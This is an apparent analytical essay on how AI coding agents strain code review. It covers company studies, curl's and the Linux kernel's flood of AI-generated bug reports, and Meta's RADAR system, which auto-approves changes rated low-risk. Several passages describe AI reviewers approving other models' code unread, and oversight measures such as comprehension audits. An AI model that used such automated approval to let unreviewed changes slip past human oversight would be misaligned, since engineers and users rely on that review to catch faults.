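The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. Careless review that let many more faults into the code would likely have raised that share. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The share of pull requests that were reverted stayed roughly constant, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of reverts nearly tripled. Whether that counts as stable quality depends on how severe the faults are, as in the earlier comparison of misaligned buttons and payment outages.

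A count of reverts also includes only the faults that somebody notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo. Suppose the online shop's agent has used the billing address to calculate sales tax, and the accountant notices when preparing the annual return. By then, dozens of later changes depend on the faulty function, so an engineer will write a correction instead of reverting the original, and the records will show a bug fix. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold with the use of AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no access to the company's problem reports, so they cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

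In the week after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer behind it was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. The similar increases suggest a busy developer more than a faulty change. This is fairly reassuring about faults that appear within days and that the same developer fixes, but we can learn little from it about other faults.

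Growth in the number of changes lowers the monthly revert rate when faults take time to surface. If engineers revert 1% of changes two months after merging them, and the number of changes grows by 10% a month, each month's reverts equal only 0.83% of that month's changes. He and his colleagues mention this effect among their caveats.

A flat revert rate also does not show that AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced. Monperrus pointed out that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. If few of the missing comments would have caught a serious fault, losing them would hardly affect the number of reverts, regardless of how well the AI reviewers worked.

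### Slower review at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that has not been peer reviewed, seems to contradict this. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the 14 November revision, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents and, like He and colleagues, use differences in adoption dates. Because they examine review as well as output, their study is the better evidence on how agents affect review at a typical firm.

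After a firm adopted agents, its lines of code rose by 44% and its pull requests by 35.7%. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, the wait for a reviewer by 59.9%, and the active review time by 58.5%. These three time figures must be separate estimates, since a total cannot grow by less than both of its parts. Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, with data up to March 2026, the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reported from the same version that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

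Firms also moved labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests grew by 35.7%, so each one received only about 6% more review labour than before (1.434/1.357 ≈ 1.06). Most of the 58.5% increase in active review time was therefore probably time when nobody was reading the change, for instance while the author prepared corrections. Pull requests also contained about 6% more code, so review labour per line hardly changed, but reviewers seem to have found more to object to.

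Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. A few days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He now describes the bottleneck as "the control doing its job". In his view, more code arrives, some of it worse, and reviewers send the bad changes back before customers see them. Returned changes nearly doubled, which supports this explanation.

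He has two reservations, and both seem right. Firms that pay to measure their engineering are probably better organised than most. Bug reports are also a poor measure of outages, on which the paper has no data, because a single severe outage would barely change the number of reports. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

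### Why the results differ

The studies agree most closely on how much review capacity grew. The company that He and colleagues studied had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, and the 655 firms put about 1.4 times as much labour into review. The similarity is partly luck, because one figure counts people and the other measures labour. Demand for review differed much more. At the 655 firms, pull requests rose by 36% and review labour by 43%, so the firms could go on reviewing as before, though with longer queues. At the company with the mandate, pull requests rose by 210%. Unless its reviewers doubled the hours they spent on review, they had less time for each pull request on average.

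Companies also differed in how much they used AI reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted an AI review tool, though adopting a tool doesn't mean relying on it. In the earlier version of the paper, AI agents wrote 23.3% of the review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume*. At the company with the mandate, an AI tool reviewed 84% of all pull requests, so engineers there had more reason to think the code had already been checked.

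Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, because the average number of comments per pull request can rise while fewer pull requests receive any. Suppose that four out of ten pull requests used to receive five comments each, an average of 2.0. If two out of ten now receive fourteen each, the average is 40% higher, at 2.8, but half as many pull requests receive comments. Something similar happened at the company with the mandate. The average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose after June 2025, while the share of pull requests with a commented review fell by nearly half. (Some of the additional comments may be developers' replies to AI reviewers.) The 38.6% rise at the 655 firms is therefore compatible with more approvals without comments there too.

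The period studied may matter most for predicting what happens next. During 2025, the company with the mandate looked much like the firms in the larger study, with more pull requests and longer waits. Its waiting times fell only in 2026, when more and more changes bypassed careful review. Chen and Stratton's averages include many firms that adopted agents recently. Their estimated effect on pull requests rose from 23% with data to March 2026 to 35.7% with data to August, though changes in the sample may account for part of the increase. If output keeps rising at these firms, some of them will probably also let more changes bypass careful review.

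The mandate may also be a cause. When a company sets a target for merged pull requests, reviewers can help colleagues reach it by approving quickly, while requesting changes slows them down. He and colleagues tested whether developers gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that they did not. It is harder to test whether the target made reviewers more lenient, because it applied to everyone at the company from the same day.

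### From code written to software released

If review is the bottleneck, finished work should increase less than code output, and it has. Chen and Stratton count the tasks that firms mark as finished in Jira, a program for tracking work. According to Jellyfish, the first preliminary version of their study, which covered about 500 companies, found no significant rise in features shipped. In the November revision, finished tasks rose 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance, while pull requests rose 35.7%.

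In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that the gains for developers on GitHub decline more steeply between writing code and releasing it. With agents that edit code while the developer works alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%, according to IT Brew. Demirer and colleagues attribute this decline to human bottlenecks in the later stages.

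Review can explain only part of this. The largest drop is between lines of code, which rose to 8.4 times the earlier level, and pull requests, which rose to 1.65 times. Reviewers normally see a change only after someone opens a pull request, so most of the additional lines either disappeared before that point or went into much larger pull requests. Larger pull requests do burden reviewers, but an agent that writes 500 lines where a person would have written 100 hasn't produced five times as much software. Releases are also a coarse measure, because a team that releases monthly publishes the same number of versions however much each one contains.

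Longer waits alone can't explain the shortfall either. If every change takes ten days instead of seven, software reaches customers three days later, but the same amount comes out each month. Output is lost only when the backlog keeps growing, when reviewers reject more, or when a finished feature takes more pull requests than before. The rise in returned changes fits the last two explanations. Reviewing has also taken time that engineers used to spend coding, which is a loss even when the backlog is stable.

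### Whether review capacity can catch up

The 43.4% rise in review labour shows that review capacity can grow, but it is hard to expand quickly because reviewers need to know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. A newly hired engineer can start giving instructions to an agent in the first week, but will need much longer to learn the code well enough to see that a change to a tax function breaks refunds.

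This helps explain why firms moved existing engineers from coding to review, since those engineers already knew the code. But each hour of coding time can be moved only once. An engineer who used to spend 16 hours a week coding and 8 reviewing would now spend about 12.4 hours coding and 11.5 reviewing if her week changed by the average percentages. If she moved her remaining coding time to review as well, she would review for 24 hours a week, three times as long as at the start. The number of pull requests at the company with the mandate slightly more than tripled in about a year. Once its engineers have no coding time left to move, a firm needs more people who know the code, or less work per review.

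Woodruff concludes that a company cannot solve the problem by hiring. He is right in the short run, but the claim is too strong as a general rule, since new engineers eventually learn a codebase and firms may prefer familiar reviewers more than they strictly need them. The earlier version of the paper found no significant change in total employment, so the firms had not yet tried hiring on a large scale.

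Chen and Stratton also simulate software output to 2031. If review continues at its present speed, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases are equivalent to steady annual growth of about 10% and 35%, respectively.

Output levels off when only coding gets faster, because each feature still has to be reviewed. Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and four to review. If writing becomes instant and the team spends all its time on review, it can finish a feature every four hours instead of every ten. That is 2.5 times as many features, the most that faster coding alone can achieve. There is no such limit if review time shrinks along with writing time.

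The simulation's results depend on present trends in coding speed continuing, and nobody has tested them against later data. Its larger figure also describes review that is really faster, which a manager may find hard to distinguish from review that has stopped. Woodruff worries about this. Better tests and smaller changes shorten the time to approval, but so does letting one model approve another's work, and a dashboard doesn't show the difference. At the company with the mandate, for example, waiting times fell in early 2026 while careful reviews still took longer than before the surge.

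### AI review and the difficulty of keeping up

Engineers already widely use AI reviewers, the obvious way to speed up review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code. But among those who had worked before AI-written code became common, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

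Newman and colleagues tested whether difficulty keeping up was related to four measures: whether people used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they saw AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

AI review may still help. The people with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, so this comparison could hide a real benefit. One interviewee built his own review agent because reviews threatened to fill eight hours a day. Among respondents, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower, while 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Even if they are right, they can fall behind as pull requests increase. If AI cuts the time for each review by a fifth while the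 number of pull requests rises by 36%, total review time still grows by about 9%.

AI review also creates work. When AI commented on a change, 89% of respondents checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half found the comments too long or complicated at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time. These reviewers have to read the AI's comments and then look for what it missed, so they save less time than the tool's speed suggests.

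The survey also gives some evidence that reviews have become less thorough. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% of respondents said more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of people who submit pull requests, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The true figures may be worse, because Newman and colleagues sent the survey only to people who had posted a comment in the previous six weeks, which excluded reviewers who approve without commenting. The response rate was only 9%, and people with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer.

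The burden seems to fall unevenly. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees because they reviewed a great deal. The interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes kept coming back, but the survey respondents, a random sample of reviewers, said both problems had become less common. Likewise, He and colleagues found that a few people with very high volumes raised the average number of reviews per person. An organisation that plans with averages may therefore overlook the few engineers who know the critical code and have the longest queues.

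Those engineers will need successors, and Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that reviewing teaches people nothing. The survey suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic. Respondents were split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. But 62% said that reviews felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and only 19% disagreed. If a junior author simply passes the reviewer's comments to an agent, neither learns from the explanation.

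Respondents picked the two most helpful remedies they had seen in use, not counting AI tools. Of these respondents, 27% chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, 26% chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended, and only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure the remedies' effects.

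The preference makes sense, though, because self-review saves the scarce reviewers time on each change and gives the work to the person who should know best what the change was for. In the tax example, the author could have said at once that the delivery address was the right one. But this works only if authors understand what they submit. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said less often. Authors who can't explain their changes would have to start their self-review by reading the code.

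## Open-source maintainers and the flood of submissions

A company can require its engineers to explain their changes and can move some of them from writing code to reviewing it. An open-source project, which publishes its code for anyone to use and improve, has much less control. Strangers send it bug reports and pull requests, and many of its *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into the code, are volunteers. The project can't count on getting twice as many maintainers when submissions double.

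curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, is an unusually well-documented case. In *The Pressure*, a blog post from 2026, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. A team of seven assesses reports of security vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit.

### What a report costs each side

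From April 2019, curl ran a *bug bounty*, which paid a reward for each confirmed vulnerability. The program paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, according to CoClaw's summary of Stenberg's posts. If someone could generate and send a report with AI for one dollar, they would make a profit of about $150 even if only one report in 1,000 was right. Three or four members of curl's team typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report, so those 1,000 reports would take at least 1,500 hours of the team's time.

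A false bug report can take longer to assess than a correct one. If a report includes a program that triggers the bug, a maintainer can run it and watch curl crash. To reject a false report, she has to convince herself that no sequence of inputs could cause the bug. Correct reports usually still take more work overall, because someone has to fix the code.

### From fabricated reports to accurate ones

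In spring 2025 Stenberg counted 520 reports in the first six years of curl's bug bounty, of which 78 were vulnerabilities and 104 were ordinary bugs. Quality then fell, and by early July only about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be vulnerabilities, according to CoClaw. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop on 31 January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

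Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, that reports had become less frequent in February, although some fabricated ones still arrived. The lull was short, and in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* he put the year's rate at a little over double that of 2025. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI, but the share that were confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts.

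In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities at their maintainers' request, sent curl 45 findings in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in the last would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the flaw it was supposed to prevent. The middle row of the table combines figures from different months, so it is approximate.

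| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to spring 2025 | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2026, before the scanner's findings | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scanner | 11% | 80% | 9% |

In 2026, reports were more often right about whether a fault was real, though not about how dangerous it was. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't show this improvement, partly because curl has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Ending the bounty probably explains little of the improvement. Better models are the more likely cause, since other projects saw the same change within weeks.

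Accurate reports can be harder on a small team than fabricated ones. Suppose assessing a report takes five hours of the team's time and fixing a real fault takes another ten. If 35% of reports identify real faults, the old share, ten reports take 85 hours. At the 2026 share of about 58%, twenty reports take 216 hours, about 2.5 times as much work for twice as many reports. The maintainers also feel obliged to do this work. Stenberg describes security reports as high-priority work that displaces everything else in the project.

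AI tools do benefit users. They led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months to May, according to Stenberg's post *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). But many of the newer findings involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities, but the body that registers them allows appeals, so they would have come back. Instead, curl has handled them in public since 26 October, in the hope that outsiders will help assess and fix them. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

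### The Linux kernel's security team

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has far more people working on it. Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counts 5,221 developers from more than 375 employers in 2025 (*Linux in the Land of LLMs*). In March 2026, he told The Register that fabricated reports had never worried him much, and that real ones had replaced them about a month earlier (*Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*).

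The kernel's security mailing list now receives five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to an estimate by the maintainer Willy Tarreau cited in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. That is at least an elevenfold increase, and most of the reports are valid. The kernel's size helps less with valid reports, because fixing them requires someone who knows the faulty code. Networking developers are the most affected, according to the announcement of a 2026 talk, Netdev's *LLMs and the kernel security process*.

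Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May mainly about duplicate bug reports. People run similar tools on the same code and find the same bugs, but they cannot see one another's reports on a private list. Maintainers therefore spend their time directing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. He wants people to treat bugs found with AI as public and send them straight to the code's maintainers. If one person's model can find a bug, an attacker's probably can too, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. This reasoning is weaker for flaws that take unusual skill or an expensive search to find.

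The kernel security team has also begun to document what counts as a vulnerability, because most of the reports it received described ordinary bugs. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, adds that the team now asks reporters for an initial fix and has funding for a full-time developer. He warns that even the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time.

The number of registered vulnerabilities fixed per kernel version rose from about 500 in the previous series to nearly 2,000 by September, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). TechSpot (2026) notes that most are minor or affect obsolete code. The maintainers have deleted a batch of old drivers that contained dozens of them. Deleting code permanently reduces the maintainers' load, but it hurts anyone who still uses that code.

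### Who reviews the changes that get merged

Maintainers also have to review pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured how often people review them in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. Many of these organisations are companies, so the results apply only loosely to volunteers. The table gives figures for pull requests merged in June 2026.

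| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, pooled | Reviewed by a person, weighted by contributor | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| From high-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

The pooled figures count every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories affect them most. The weighted figures average the repositories' review rates, with each repository weighted by its number of core contributors. Suppose a repository with 5 core contributors merges 1,000 AI-written changes and reviews half of them, while one with 45 merges 100 and reviews 90 of them. The pooled rate is 54% and the weighted rate is 86%.

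The pooled rate is the better guide to how much unreviewed code gets merged. The weighted rate better describes the projects where most contributors work, and there the gap between AI and other changes disappears. The gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many AI-written changes but have few core contributors. The comparison is also less clear because much AI use leaves no trace and is counted in the first row.

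The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone and did not check for AI use, though their term for the owners, "fleet operators", suggests people running many agents. People reviewed only about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. In repositories active throughout the study, the review rate was still 43.6% in June 2026, so newer repositories account for much of the decline. By the paper's counts, high-volume accounts produced 15% of the merged pull requests that month but 39% of the unreviewed ones.

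For changes without detected AI use, review comments per thousand lines have fallen by more than half from 3.96 in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention, but most of the decline comes from longer changes. Their data imply that the average reviewed change in this group grew from about 370 lines to 600, while its comments fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to comment on. AI-written changes received about as many comments each as the others.

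A reviewer's approval doesn't show that anyone understands the code, so Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of up to about ninety minutes, those people would have to explain, without AI, how the work functions and why they built it that way. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until they could. In an invented example, every change to a system has passed its tests and been reviewed, but the team leader says the system excludes incomplete test runs from a ranking when it actually fills in the missing results with typical values.

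If teams could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they could not explain 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. The method can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it will miss most individual bad changes. Nobody has tried it yet, and Bodkin and colleagues designed it for leading AI companies, which can pay expert auditors and order employees to attend. A volunteer project can only ask a contributor to explain a change, then close the pull request if the answer is poor.

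### Ways to ration attention

In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. No emergency arose and no customer objected. But a pause also shuts out the most valuable reports. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw through which a malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on a user's computer. If she had found it on 1 July, curl's users would have waited a month longer for the fix. A pause may also only postpone the work. The release that covered July contained nine security fixes from ten weeks, and the next contained 22 from six weeks, though a rise in incoming reports could explain some of the increase.

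Limits per contributor, such as arXiv's two papers a month, would most restrict productive and honest researchers. At two reports a month, Anthropic would need almost two years to send curl its 45 findings. The limit wouldn't stop a hundred people from sending one bad report each, or one person from sending a hundred through enough accounts.

Filtering by reputation, as the Pi project does, shuts out newcomers. Of the 85 contributors to curl's 8.22.0 release, 55 were new. A project that turns newcomers away may later lack maintainers, much like the firms in Catalini and colleagues' model that stop training juniors. Reputation is also a poor guide to which changes need review. At least 33 of the 42 high-volume accounts in Bodkin and colleagues' data belonged to project members or approved collaborators.

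A refundable deposit would reverse the incentive of a bounty, because senders would lose money when they were wrong. If being right is worth v to the sender and being wrong forfeits a deposit D, sending a report is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds D/(D + v). With a deposit of $20, a researcher who values the credit at $100 would send any report with a better than 1 in 6 chance of being right. Someone who reports a fault as a courtesy, and values being right at $2, would have to be 91% sure. Deposits would therefore deter helpful users and people who cannot easily pay, but have little effect on a well-funded company.

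Asking for evidence is a better way to make senders share the burden, because their work also saves maintainers time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel team won't process a report that doesn't name the affected versions. Torvalds also wants reporters to write a fix. These demands shut out users who have hit a real fault but cannot reproduce or repair it. AI has also made such evidence easy to produce, so it no longer shows that the sender put in much effort. A program that triggers the fault is still useful because a maintainer can run it, regardless of who wrote it. Proposed fixes save less time, and curl's maintainers usually had to rework those that came with the scanner's findings.

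Automated triage uses software to decide what people look at first. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes how coding agents sort the pull requests to his open-source projects by risk. He then checks the apparently safe ones quickly and the dangerous ones carefully. He also cites research that used simple features, such as size and file type, to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most review effort. If maintainers used such a filter to reject submissions, it would wrongly exclude large but necessary changes, and a language model might dismiss a real fault because the fault was unfamiliar.

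Maintainers can check for such mistakes by auditing a random sample of the rejected submissions. This takes far less work than the audits in the first section, because real faults are common among security reports. If one in ten rejections is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrongly rejected submission.

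## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

Open-source maintainers can sort submissions by risk, but a person usually still decides what to merge. At Meta, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves code changes that it rates as low-risk and sends the rest to human reviewers. Many of the approved changes enter the company's shared code without anyone having read them.

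Meta built RADAR because its engineers were falling behind. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the number of lines in the average change that a person landed rose by 105.9%. ("Landing" is Meta's word for merging.) Together, these figures imply that each developer's output of code roughly tripled, since 1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. Reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending changes, according to Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*

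### How an AI-written change gets through

An agent at Meta might delete a function that no program seems to use any more. It would follow a *runbook*, instructions for one kind of routine task, and propose similar deletions in thousands of places.

RADAR first checks where the change comes from. Meta admits only automated sources whose earlier changes landed safely, caused little controversy and seldom had to be reverted. RADAR also checks a runbook's record over the past 60 days. The results of thousands of similar changes are good evidence about the next one, as long as nobody has changed the runbook's instructions or replaced the model that follows them.

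RADAR then applies some fixed rules. Even when the risk score is low, it won't approve changes to open-source code, changes that need an additional reviewer, or changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial reporting.

The third test is the risk score, and a change passes if its risk is low enough compared with all other changes. In some parts of Meta, a change from a runbook on an approved list has to be among the safest 50%. Changes from other runbooks and from AI bots have to be among the safest 20%. One organisation within Meta has loosened the threshold for bots so much that the score filters out almost nothing, so the decision there depends on the next test.

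In that test, a language model reads the code for harmless patterns, such as the removal of unused code or the addition of log messages, and for signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgement. If the change alters what the program does, the model has to decide whether the new behaviour is correct. It must rate its confidence about every part of the change at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person. An 8 is a rating, so it doesn't mean that 80% of such approvals are right. The reviewing model may also make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the change. For example, if a program builds the name of the deleted function while it runs, a search of the code won't find the call, and both models may conclude that the function is unused.

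Even changes that pass every test are subject to a daily cap, which Meta sets between 10 and 2,000 changes for each runbook. If a runbook contains a mistake that nobody notices for three days, a cap of 10 allows up to 30 faulty changes, while a cap of 2,000 allows up to 6,000. The cap limits repeated errors even when the risk score and the language model are both wrong.

Finally, RADAR waits for a set time so that a person can still reject the change, and lands it if nobody objects. Besanson's purchasing rule did the opposite and refused the order when nobody answered. Meta's default seems reasonable for deleted code, which an engineer can restore, but less so for anything irreversible. The delay protects the company only if someone checks the change, and people have little reason to look closely at changes from a source that lands 2,000 routine ones a day.

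The simplest automated changes skip most of these steps. For example, a script that renames a function throughout the code applies the same fixed rule to every edit. People approve the script once, and RADAR accepts its changes without an AI review of each one.

### Changes written by people

RADAR reviews changes written by people in two stages. It first checks that the author has a suitable job or has landed more than ten changes in the past year, and belongs to a team with an on-call rotation, so someone is available if the change causes trouble. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The automated tests must be in an acceptable state, and the change must not touch certain files or contain certain phrases. The language model then reviews the change, and by default the change's risk score must be among the lowest 5%.

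If a change passes, its author may land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change also meets those, nobody has to review it. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

Reviewing a change after it lands shortens the wait but doesn't save review time, because a colleague still has to read it. It also weakens the review, because a reviewer who finds a fault can no longer withhold approval and has to persuade someone to undo work that already seems to function.

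The default threshold is stricter for people than for bots, perhaps because a runbook does one narrow task and has a known record, while an engineer may write anything. About 26% of changes pass the first stage, far more than expected with a 5% limit. This is probably because either many teams have loosened the default or the figure excludes changes that were never eligible.

### How well the risk score sorts changes

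To produce the score, Meta trained a model on past changes, labeled by whether they had caused a serious incident. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe the method in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The model learns to write 1 after a change that caused an incident and 0 after one that didn't. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to writing 1.

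Suppose 100 out of 100,000 code changes cause incidents, and flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60 of those 100. Then about 1 in 167 of the 10,000 flagged changes causes an incident, compared with 1 in 2,250 of the other 90,000. Incident-causing changes are therefore 13.5 times as common in the flagged group, which makes flagging very useful for deciding what people should read first. But if nobody reads the other 90,000 changes, 40% of the incident-causing changes get no human review.

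Published results for an early version were weaker than this. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several models on Meta's historical data. The simplest was a logistic regression that used about a dozen facts on each change, such as its size and the author's experience with the files. The best was a language model Meta had trained on its own past changes.

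| Share of changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught by the regression | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The last row matters most for RADAR, which is meant to identify changes at the safe end of the ranking. Even with the best model, the half of changes ranked safest contained about 11% of those that caused incidents. The other tests have to catch these.

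Unlike the regression, a language model can read the code. The regression could flag a change that only added comments, because the same file had once been involved in an incident. But the code doesn't always show the danger. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, gives the example of a twelve-line change that adds an index to a database table with fifty million rows. The change can lock the table and stop the whole service. It would be harmless on a small table, but a model that sees only the change can't tell how large the table is.

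Because the threshold is a rank, the exempt share stays at half however many changes there are, as long as Meta keeps updating the ranking. When output doubles, the number of changes in the riskier half also doubles, and human reviewers fall behind again. To keep their workload constant, Meta would have to exempt the safest 75% of changes, then the safest 87.5% after another doubling. Each step would exempt changes that the company had previously considered too risky, unless the score improved or the agents made fewer mistakes.

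Meta first used the score to relax *code freezes*, periods such as the Christmas season when a company stops most changes to avoid outages. Mockus and Abreu (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report that the score held back only 16% of changes during the winter freeze of 2023. Compared with the previous year, 42% more changes landed and outages fell by 52%, so there were about a third as many outages per change. Meta (2025) reports that more than 10,000 changes landed during a major partner event in 2024 with minimal effect on users.

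These results are encouraging, but they compare one season with another, and much else at Meta may have changed in between. Meta also used the score for an easier task during freezes, deciding whether a change could land now or had to wait. Engineers still reviewed that code, whereas in RADAR the score helps determine whether anyone reads the code.

Amazon's Prime Video has tested a score for the same purpose. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the score caught 78.8% of risky changes in past data and that 92.6% of its alarms were correct. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents. If the test data had the same share of risky changes, the score would flag about 43 of every 1,000 changes. Of those, 39 would be risky, and the score would miss another 11 risky changes. If half of the changes in the test data were risky instead, only about 40% of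 the score's alarms would be correct in ordinary use. Prime Video plans to run the score silently during live events before relying on it.

### What RADAR's low incident rate shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. On its busiest days, it has reviewed 25,000. After Meta loosened the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the approval rate reached about 60%. If each human review takes ten minutes, approving 60% of 25,000 changes saves 2,500 hours in a day, the work of more than 300 people. This probably overstates the time saved, because many of the changes are simple, and Meta might never have let its bots propose so many if people had to read them all.

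Engineers reverted the changes that RADAR reviewed at one third the rate of other changes, and those changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, and Meta didn't assign changes to it at random, so these rates don't show that automatic review is safer than human review.

Suppose that 100,000 low-risk changes would cause one incident if people reviewed them and two if RADAR did, while 100,000 other changes cause 100 incidents despite human review. RADAR's incident rate would then be one fiftieth of the rate for the other changes, as Meta reports, even though replacing the human reviewers had doubled the number of incidents among low-risk changes. With different numbers, the ratio could be the same and RADAR could have prevented incidents. Meta's statistical tests show that the differences are too large to be chance,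 but not whether RADAR led to more or fewer incidents than human review of the same changes would have.

The risk score alone could explain much of the difference. In the 2024 figures, the safer half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half. Excluding certain areas, vetting sources and having the language model review changes would lower the incident rate further. Some of that further reduction may come from the language model finding real faults, which would be an achievement of the system, and some from leaving difficult work to people. The ratio also improves as RADAR takes over more of the easy changes, because those left for people become riskier on average.

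Meta's calculation may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Meta divides by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it declined to land. Any declined changes that their authors abandoned could not have caused an incident. If none of the declined changes landed, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about 1/31 of theirs. The true rates are probably between these and Meta's figures, since people presumably landed many of the declined changes after reviewing them.

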